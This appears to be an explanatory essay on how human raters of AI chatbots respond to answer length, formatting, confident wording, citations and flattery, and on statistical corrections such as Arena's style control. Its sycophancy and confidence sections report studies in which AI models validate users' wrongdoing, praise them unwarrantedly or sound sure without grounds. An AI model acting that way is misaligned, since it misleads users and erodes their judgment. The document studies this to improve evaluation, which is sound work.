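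Raters also differ in how long they like answers to be. In PRISM, 24% of participants asked at least once in their written comments for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. These are low estimates, because the software that sorted the comments missed most indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later scores, so the requests reflected a real difference in how they judged answers.

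Chen and colleagues estimated how much people differ in the weight they give to length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. The spread is uncertain, since a method with fewer assumptions could not confirm it. Still, two projects could get different averages just by recruiting different people.

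Age and nationality probably do not explain much. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. Professional knowledge might matter more, but MedArena has too few votes to show whether clinicians treat length differently from everyone else.

The models have changed too. PRISM's answers had a median of 57 words, partly because the researchers capped their length, and an extra sentence can add a lot to an answer that short. Current models often write several hundred words. In compar:IA, the advantage of length was 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones. As models write more by default, extra length should therefore win fewer votes. But newer models alone cannot explain why compar:IA and HUMAINE disagree, because both include votes from 2026.

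### Bold text and lists

The projects' results agree more closely on formatting than on length. Bold text had a positive effect on raters' preferences in compar:IA, MedArena and Liu's analysis of Arena. Its odds ratio in MedArena was about 1.88, far larger than any other feature's. Lists, by contrast, had a non-significant advantage of 1.7% in compar:IA's joint regression. Liu found a slight penalty for bullet points, and MedArena found a substantial penalty for lists, with an odds ratio of about 0.67.

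Clinicians may dislike lists that name possibilities without explaining them. One praised an answer for having more information "instead of just a list". But the way MedArena counted lists could also have produced this result. Models start each bullet point with an asterisk or hyphen and a space, and put two asterisks on each side of a bold phrase. The MedArena paper describes its list count as the number of hyphens or asterisks followed by a space. Taken literally, this would also count the end of many bold phrases. The effects of lists and bold would then have been hard to separate in the regression, which could have made one coefficient too high and the other too low.

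Formatting can also vary for reasons unrelated to how good a model is. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the connection that Showdown used. Both ranked low, which is consistent with users preferring formatted answers. They might have ranked higher in an application that asked them for headings and bold text.

The effect of formatting also seems to depend on the user's request. Zilinskas and colleagues used keywords to sort the French prompts by task. Code blocks had an advantage of 13.1% when people asked for code and a disadvantage of 6.1% when they asked for a piece of writing. Bold text had an advantage of 34.7% for summaries, but for translations the estimate was −11.8%, with a margin of error that included zero. The sorting was crude, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category. Still, the pattern suggests that voters respond partly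 to whether formatting is useful, since people who always liked formatted text would also like it in a translation.

There is independent evidence that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, covering 12,201 people, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis improved how much people remembered from teaching materials and how well they applied it. Those people were studying a text rather than choosing between two, so the benefit may be smaller for someone who wants a quick answer. Still, voters who choose the answer with clearer headings could be right about which one will help them more.

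### Padding and information

Two equally long answers can contain very different amounts of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* made an early attempt to separate length from information. It treated the quality that a judge sees in an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer and usually grows with length. The paper measured it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question.

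GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals. One version repeated the same answer three times, adding length but no information, and won less than half of its comparisons. A version filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. A version written to cover every relevant aspect thoroughly beat the original, and the original beat a version limited to the most important points. GPT-4 therefore favored longer answers only when the extra text added relevant information.

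In a small study, human raters ranked the informative versions in the same order. Against the benchmark's standard reference answers, the concise version won 10.8% of comparisons and the thorough version won 61.6%. When the reference answers were about as long as the version being tested, the win rates were 29.6% and 56.0%. Matching the lengths removed about half of the gap in win rates between the two versions.

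The split is a limited guide to what users need, because information mass measures how much information an answer contains, and more is not always useful. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer that discussed the question for more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The extra discussion did contain information, but the task hardly required it.

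Results from real votes fit the distinction between padding and information reasonably well. Among the longer answers on compar:IA, vocabulary variety gave an advantage of 16.5%, compared with 6.3% for length. Among the shorter ones, variety gave only 4.5%. This could mean that once an answer is long enough, voters prefer new information to more text. Variety is an imperfect sign of new information, though, since technical subjects also need more varied words. Some of HUMAINE's participants complained that a model wrote "a thesis every time" but chose it anyway because its answers contained more.

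MedArena's clinicians gave similar reasons when they explained 153 of their votes in writing. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and fewer mentioned accuracy. A clinician who wants detail will often choose the longer answer.

But people can also mistake length for knowledge. PRISM's participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but nobody checked whether they were. Longer answers usually contain more facts, so some of these ratings were probably right. Others may have come from assuming that a long answer must be well informed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were longer than losing ones, while models that won more comparisons tended to score worse on measures important for safety.

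A preference for longer answers therefore does not by itself show that raters made mistakes. Suppose someone asks how to take a medicine, and one answer gives only the dose while another also warns against drinking alcohol with it. If the second answer wins, the measured effect of length rises, but it would rise just as much if that answer had won by stating the dose twice. Finding no effect of length does not show that raters judged well either, because they might reward padding on some questions and overlook an important warning on others, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

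## Confidence and flattery

A reader can see how much bold text an answer has and decide whether it helps. Confident wording is harder to judge because it is a claim about the answer itself. An AI that writes "this is definitely safe" implies that it has good grounds for saying so, and a reader who cannot check the facts has little else to go on. If the AI lacks those grounds, the reader forms a false belief about whether the answer is right and votes based on it.

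Praise can do the same to people's beliefs about themselves. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound, and reads that it is brilliant, may rate the answer highly because they now think the plan is brilliant. They believe the answer is both accurate and pleasant, so they aren't knowingly giving up accuracy for praise. Asking raters to judge accuracy instead of overall preference doesn't solve this, because the wording can affect their judgment of accuracy too.

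### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment that measured this effect. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. Two others were to use simple or complex language.

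One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the two sets of checks gave these rates of factual error:

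| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones.

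The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly 6 answers against 14 and could be due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance. Like the crowd, the researchers could see the tone, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

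Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. The crowd's error rates were close, at 5.1% for simple answers and 4.4% for complex ones, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers.

Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the instructions changed what the answers contained as well as how they sounded. For example, raters were right to mark down an answer from one model with the cautious instruction, which was asked how to make sloe gin but replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin.

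In the same study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression had apparently affected their judgment of the facts. Similarly, an authoritative tone could make a good first impression that leads raters to miss errors.

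### Confidence that matches accuracy

A cleaner test is to change the wording while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. For each answer, they had the model write explanations in which it said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasoning.

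Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer much more when the model said it was sure, and more when the explanation was longer, even though the answer was the same. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they trusted a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one was 57% when they saw only the statement of certainty and 54% when they saw a long explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

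*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 28 people who predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

But confidence can also be useful information. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments these probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well. They scored between 75% and 78% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, so that the model said it was sure only when the probability was high. People's estimates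 of how likely the answers were to be right were closer to the truth in these cases, and they separated right from wrong answers better.

Favoring confident answers is a sensible rule for raters if models sound confident only when they are likely to be right, but it leads to mistakes if a model sounds equally sure of everything.

HUMAINE's results suggest that voters do not reward models for calibration, which means stating only as much confidence as the evidence supports. Prolific found that better-calibrated answers did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91 per standard deviation, which would lower an even chance of winning to about 48%. It concluded that people reward unfounded certainty. However, an AI judge scored the calibration, and it may have given high marks to answers simply because they contained many caveats. Part of the effect could come from voters who reasonably disliked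 caveats that made an answer longer without warning them about a real doubt.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation also suggests that a claim is well supported, and most readers will not open every link to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web before answering. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it accompanied and label the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

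Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more supporting citations won more often, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones. The coefficients on the natural-log scale were 0.29 and 0.27, or odds ratios of about 1.3. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that voters may respond to the mere presence of citations.

The analysis is correlational. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, and voters may have wanted the extra claims. Many of the irrelevant citations were also nearly relevant, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, so voters would have noticed the problem only by reading the page closely. Still, if voters had checked the links, irrelevant citations should have helped an answer much less than supporting ones.

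Some of the raters' preferences about sources look careless but may be reasonable. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, while those that cited community blogs and social media did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events.

### Flattery and the strength of the model

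Researchers call unwarranted agreement or praise sycophancy, but they measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured agreement with false statements, approval of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question their descriptions of a situation. A result about one of these behaviors may not apply to the others.

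HUMAINE's AI judge also scored each answer for sycophancy. When Prolific pooled all the votes, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an odds ratio of 1.33 for winning, which would raise an even chance to 57%. When Prolific added a term for each model's strength to the regression, the odds ratio fell to about 1.12, which would raise an even chance to 53%. That is a drop of about 60% on the regression's log scale.

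As with length, the pooled figure includes differences between models. If friendlier models also gave better answers, a pooled analysis would credit flattery with wins that came from better answers.

Prolific attributes the difference to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but such models lose often, which would make flattery look less successful and lower the pooled figure. The pooled figure can be higher only if the models that flattered more also won more on average. This is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models relying on flattery are mostly near the bottom of its ranking.

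Errors in the AI judge's scores may explain some of the drop. Small differences between one model's answers are harder to score reliably than large differences between models, and unreliable scores make an effect look smaller. In that case, 1.12 would understate how much voters reward flattery.

Flattering answers were preferred, but not because they served the user's goal better. Sycophancy had almost no correlation with how well an answer achieved that goal (0.04), and adjusting for goal achievement left the preference for flattering answers unchanged.

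### What agreement does to people

People who get flattering answers may also change their minds about their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared how 11 language models and human advisers responded when people described something they had done. The models approved of these actions about 50% more often than the humans did.

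The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone asked whether they were wrong to hang their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

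In both experiments, people who got the agreeable AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They described the AI as objective or fair about as often as the other group did, so many of them apparently believed they had received an independent opinion. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues again found that agreeable AI made people less willing to make amends.

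The live experiment cannot show how much people liked the agreement itself, because the other AI was told to treat their actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people probably rated it lower because it condemned them. Some of the agreement may also have been deserved, since nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. One version, included for comparison, had no special instructions. Two were told to be agreeable, to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful.

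People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, simulated users kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The objective version answered accurately 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one.

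These ratings suggest that people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. But the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, so there may have been little room for more agreement to raise its ratings. Each study also had only about 50 users per version, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in HUMAINE.

An agreeable AI can mislead people without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. Among people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the person's guess. Fact-checkers would find nothing wrong with these examples, because each one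 follows the rule.

People sometimes see through flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the AI was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere or manipulative.

### When the user asks for the tone

A tone that is a fault in one answer can be what the user wanted in another. Arena extended its style control to emoji and emotional tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones from very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful). Adjusting for tone and emoji along with the earlier style features lowered the rank of models such as Grok 3 and raised that of Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally.

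Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This win rate does not adjust for model strength, and Arena warns that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated.

More surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask the AI to make fun of them, with prompts such as "Roast me". A sarcastic answer fits that request better than a polite one, but it would be a serious fault if someone were asking about a rash.

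Arena's labels cannot distinguish these cases, because Gemini was instructed to ignore the user's messages and classify only the AI's tone. Praise raises the same problem, because an average effect of positive tone combines requests that call for different responses. A person who wants a toast for a friend's birthday expects more enthusiasm than the facts strictly support, while a novelist who asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers needs an honest opinion.

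### Choosing warmth knowingly

People can also want warmth or firmness without asking for it, and know what they are getting. A runner nervous before a first marathon may want encouragement from an AI even though they know it has no information about their fitness. Someone who asks where to eat may prefer one clear recommendation to a balanced review of six restaurants, even though they realize the best two are about equally good.

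Some of HUMAINE's raters seem to have made such choices deliberately. In about 17% of the votes with a clear winner, the rater preferred one model overall but scored the other higher on at least one of the four qualities. Prolific calls these votes conscious trade-offs. Raters were slightly less keen to use these winners again (4.27 out of 5) than winners that were better on every quality (4.52). But raters can only make deliberate trade-offs between differences they have noticed, so someone who missed a factual error did not knowingly accept it.

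The evidence that people value a clear commitment is weaker. Prolific lists it among the things that decide close votes. But when Prolific had an AI model score answers for features like this, without showing it which answer had won, the scores made Prolific's predictions slightly worse.

Warmth does not require unwarranted agreement. For their experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote each answer in both a friendly and a more machine-like style. Taking participants' side changed how far they thought they were in the right, but the friendly style did not. An AI can therefore tell someone kindly that they behaved badly, and a rater who prefers the kind version to a cold one has not necessarily been misled.

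### The disclosure test

These cases suggest that a mistake can be told from a real preference by asking whether the rater would still choose the answer after learning that its confidence or praise was unwarranted.

A rater who chose an answer because it confidently called a wild mushroom edible would almost surely change their vote on learning that the AI had no basis for its confidence. The original vote therefore did not match their considered preference. The marathon runner, however, might keep the encouraging answer even after learning that the AI would have encouraged anyone, because the encouragement was part of what made the answer worth choosing.

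Passing the test does not make an answer correct, since someone might knowingly prefer a comforting falsehood about a late relative.

Evaluators also have to establish whether the confidence, praise or support in an answer was unwarranted. For factual claims, they can check how often a model's confident answers are correct. One correct answer isn't enough, because it may be correct by chance. To check praise for an essay, they need an independent opinion of the essay, and in a quarrel between friends they may have no way to find out who deserved the support.

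*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. In it, 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with an AI that always took their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. Two more groups saw a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

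The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings about agreement slightly lowered people's trust in the AI, how objective they found it and how likely they were to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Only the warning that mentioned harm also lowered their rating of the answers' quality. People felt just as understood and cared for as before. The warnings did not measurably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

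Cheng and colleagues had suggested that people might like flattery less once they could see it. The lower ratings offer some support for this, but the shift was small. Everyone in the later experiment talked to the agreeable AI, so the results cannot show how much of its advantage over a less agreeable one the warnings removed.

Knowing about a bias may also not remove it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery still affected people who recognized it as insincere. If AI flattery works the same way, it may still sway a rater who has read a warning, in which case the second vote will not fully reflect their considered preference.

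The warnings were also general. Someone can accept that a chatbot often flatters people and still believe it was right about their own quarrel. A more direct test would give raters information about the specific answer they are judging, such as that three experienced editors thought the essay it praised was weak. Raters who have already voted might stick to their choice to seem consistent, so some should get this information before they vote.

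## What a statistical correction computes

A statistical correction estimates how raters would have voted if two answers had matched in length or formatting. The usual method uses votes already collected on unedited answers. Some of these comparisons pair a long answer with a short one and others pair two of similar length, so evaluators can estimate how much length affects the vote by comparing the results.

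Suppose raters compare model A with model B 500 times. In 400 comparisons, A's answer is twice as long as B's, and A wins 300 of them. In the other 100, the answers are equally long, and A wins 50.

| A's answer | Comparisons | A wins | Win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as B's | 400 | 300 | 75% | 191 |
| Same length as B's | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| All | 500 | 350 | 70% | 147 |

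Over all 500 comparisons, A leads by about 147 points. When the answers are equally long, it has no lead, so the corrected gap is 0.

### Style control

Li and colleagues introduced style control on Arena in August 2024, in a post also published as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026).

The method starts from the ordinary Bradley-Terry regression. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model.

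Li and colleagues then add columns that describe how the two answers differ in style. They chose four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz))).

Here a and b are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length, and γ (gamma) is the weight of that difference. The same γ applies to every pair of models on the site. Each further style feature adds its own weight and difference, and the site estimates all the strengths and weights together. It then publishes only the strengths as the corrected scores, which is the same as setting every style difference to zero. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which uses the same method, states the question as "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

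Twenty extra tokens are easier to notice in a short answer than in a long one, so Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. This gives 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. They then rescale each feature by its standard deviation so the weights are comparable.

In the example, z is 0.33 whenever A's answer is twice as long, and 0 when the lengths match. (Rescaling would change the size of γ but not the result.) The equal-length comparisons give

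a − b = ln(50/50) = 0,

and the others give

a − b + 0.33γ = ln(300/100) = 1.10.

So γ is about 3.3, and the two models have the same strength. The regression attributes A's whole lead to the length term, which multiplies A's odds of winning by 3 when its answer is twice as long as the other model's.

The corrected gap is less certain than the raw one because it depends on only 100 equal-length comparisons. Its 95% margin of error is about 68 points, compared with 33 for the raw gap.

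Real answers are rarely exactly equal in length, so the regression has to assume how the effect of length changes with the size of the difference. Style control assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with z. Under this assumption, going from equal length to twice as long helps an answer as much as going from twice to five times as long, since each step adds 0.33 to z. If raters like a somewhat longer answer but not an enormous one, the correction will be too small for some pairs and too large for others.

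In Arena's votes from August 2024, length had a weight of 0.249 per standard deviation. That is an odds ratio of 1.28, which would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031.

In LMSYS's tables, the correction lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top-ranked version of ChatGPT stayed first. The post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with all four features included, that model stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

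Adding features to a Bradley-Terry model was already standard practice in statistics. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) studies the general version, in which the features can be anything an analyst can measure.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier corrected an AI judge's votes in a similar way. In the AlpacaEval test, the model being tested and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

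Dubois and colleagues first fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + φt + d))).

Here m is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, t is the difference in length, φ (phi) is its weight, and d adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. They then set t to 0, calculated a new probability for each instruction, and averaged the results. The corrected figure is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

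If B were the baseline and the instructions needed no adjustment, A's corrected win rate would be 50%, which matches the gap of 0 that style control gives.

The two methods measure length differently. Dubois and colleagues divide the difference by its standard deviation and then apply tanh, which levels off at 1 for large differences. If the standard deviation is 300 tokens, a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.07, whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. For answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, their formula gives almost 1, while Li and colleagues' formula gives 0.33, the same as for 20 and 40. Which formula is better depends on how judges react to length, and the analyst has to choose one before fitting the regression.

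Style control also uses one length weight for all models, while Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate one for each tested model. A shared weight is an average across models, so if one model's extra words are useful and another's are padding, it lowers the first model's score too much and the second's too little. Separate weights avoid this, but each must be estimated from a single model's answers.

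Dubois and colleagues tested their correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. For one version of GPT-4, concise answers won against its ordinary answers 22.9% of the time, and detailed answers won 64.3% of the time. After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%, so asking for detail did much less to raise a model's score. The concise answers still scored lower, perhaps because they left out something useful or because the correction did not remove the whole effect of length.

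### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose A's and B's answers contain equally good information, but A's often include everything twice. Raters mistake the repetition for extra content and choose A 75% of the time. They choose A only half the time when its answers have no repetition. A's lead comes entirely from the repetition, so a ranking of answer quality should remove that lead.

Now suppose that 100 of the questions ask for simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, and 400 ask for explanations, such as why a loaf of bread collapsed in the oven. The models answer the factual questions equally well in one line. For the explanations, A lists the likely causes and explains how to check each one, while B names a single cause. Raters choose A's explanations 75% of the time because they are more helpful. A's 70% win rate therefore reflects better answers, and a corrected gap of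 0 would wrongly imply that the two models are equally good.

The votes and lengths are identical in both cases, so the regression gives the same result. More votes would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same win rates.

The gap that reflects raters' considered preference could also lie between the raw 147 points and the corrected 0. Suppose some of A's extra text is useful and some is padding, and raters who thought it over would choose A in 60% of the 400 longer cases. They would then choose A in 290 of the 500 comparisons, or 58%, a gap of about 56 points.

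A recent experiment by Huang and colleagues had a similar result. They had ten AI systems each train a chat model from the same starting point, then asked people to compare the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's version led the best of the ten by 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) without correction, but by only 1 point (1,095 to 1,094) with style control. People may have rewarded NVIDIA's version only for its presentation, or its answers may have been more complete. Chance could also explain the original lead, since the ratings used only 795 votes across 11 models.

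The same ambiguity remains in compar:IA's much larger dataset. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with heavier formatting tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Heavy formatting may have swayed voters, or better models may have organized their answers more clearly. The same models lost most when ratings were corrected for formatting, with a correlation of −0.98 between how much a model formatted and how its rating changed, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this only confirms that the correction worked as designed.

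### Confounders and mediators

When A explains the collapsed loaf better than B, its knowledge makes its answer longer, and the longer answer wins the vote. Length is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause has its effect. Correcting for length removes the part of A's advantage that comes through longer answers. The remaining part, called the direct effect, is zero in this case.

That zero correctly describes what would happen at equal length. If A had to keep its explanation to B's word count, it would leave out most of the causes and win only half of the comparisons. But someone who wants to know which model explains things better should not remove the advantage A gets from covering more causes.

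A confounder is a factor that influences both the feature being studied and the vote. Li and colleagues give worked reasoning as an example of a confounder that their method does not account for. Suppose A solves math problems step by step while B guesses. Writing out the steps makes A's answers longer and more often correct. Raters choose the correct answer regardless of length. But the regression has no measure of correctness, so it attributes A's wins to length.

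In this case, the correction is wrong even about what would happen at equal length. If someone shortened A's solutions to the length of B's and kept the correct results, A would still win 75% of those comparisons, but the corrected gap would remain 0.

| Why A wins when its answer is longer | A's win rate if someone shortened those answers | Is a corrected gap of 0 right at equal length? | Is it right about quality? |
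|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats itself | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| It includes more useful content, which shortening removes | 50% | Yes | No |
| Working step by step makes it more often correct | 75% | No | No |

Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and say they are estimating a direct effect. Li and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics but call length a confounder, adding that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". In the strict sense, length cannot confound a comparison between models on Arena, because the site chooses the two models before either one writes anything, so length can only be a result of that choice.

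### Over-adjustment

Statisticians call it over-adjustment when a correction removes part of the effect an analyst wanted to measure. In the loaf example, the corrected ranking is over-adjusted if it is meant to measure quality.

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, ran into this problem while studying investment advice. Han had trained a model to write shorter, plainer answers. The median length of its answers to a set of general prompts fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Required statements, such as warnings that investors could lose their money, became about 22 percentage points less common in its investment answers.

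Han first tried to adjust for length with a regression. The estimate changed sign, as if the training had made warnings more common. But the training had also shortened the answers, and shorter answers have less room for warnings. Adjusting for length therefore excluded one of the ways the training could reduce warnings. Han discarded the regression and ran an experiment instead.

Over-adjustment can also affect models that learn from votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both weakened the link between length and reward but made the models worse at predicting which answer people preferred. On prompts where people favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. If people favored those answers because the prompts needed detail, the methods had removed useful information.

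### Choosing the features

Analysts can add any measurable feature to the regression, including features other than style. If an evaluator counted the correct facts in each answer and added the count, the regression would adjust for it in the same way as it does for bold text. The corrected score would then estimate how models would rank if their answers contained equally many correct facts, and a model that won because its answers contained more correct facts would lose its lead.

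The choice of features strongly affected the ranking on compar:IA. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places and GPT-5.3 rose 18. When they also adjusted for length and seven measures of language, gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. This larger adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

That adjustment included vocabulary variety, so it could lower the score of a model whose words were more varied because its answers were more specific. Zilinskas and colleagues advise sites to say what their corrections remove and to describe removing it as a design choice.

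Leaving out a feature also affects the result, as the estimates for bold text on compar:IA showed. In LMSYS's analysis, adding length to the formatting features reduced the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031.

Such a correction can change a model's rank considerably. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th before correction, 14th after correction for length alone, 8th after correction for formatting alone, and 10th after correction for both.

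Small datasets make it even harder to divide the credit. Huang and colleagues estimated the weights separately in two rounds, with 795 votes in the first and 1,096 in the second:

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headings | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

Bold text had one of the stronger effects in the first round and no measurable effect in the second. Raters' tastes probably did not change that much in a week or two. The models had changed between the rounds, and the first-round effect may have been very small, since its 95% interval ran from 0.030 to 0.445.

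A ranking can be stable even when the regression's weights are not. If a model's answers have both more bold text and more lists than its rivals', the regression can overestimate the effect of one feature and underestimate the other's, yet still get their combined effect about right. How the effect is divided between features matters more for a model with an unusual combination, such as many lists but very short answers.

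### Models that never match in length

The example has 100 comparisons in which A and B wrote equally long answers. Suppose instead that A's answer was always exactly twice as long, and A won 350 of 500. The votes then give only one equation,

a − b + 0.33γ = ln(350/150) = 0.85,

for two unknowns: the gap in strength and the weight of length. Many combinations fit perfectly.

| A's lead in strength | Factor by which extra length multiplies A's odds | Predicted win rate |
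|---|---|---|
| 147 points | 1.00 | 70% |
| 0 points | 2.33 | 70% |
| −100 points | 4.15 | 70% |

A could be better than the other model, equal to it or clearly worse. Software will often give an answer anyway, because many regressions include regularization, a penalty on large weights that selects one of the combinations. The votes fit all the combinations equally well, so the penalty determines the result.

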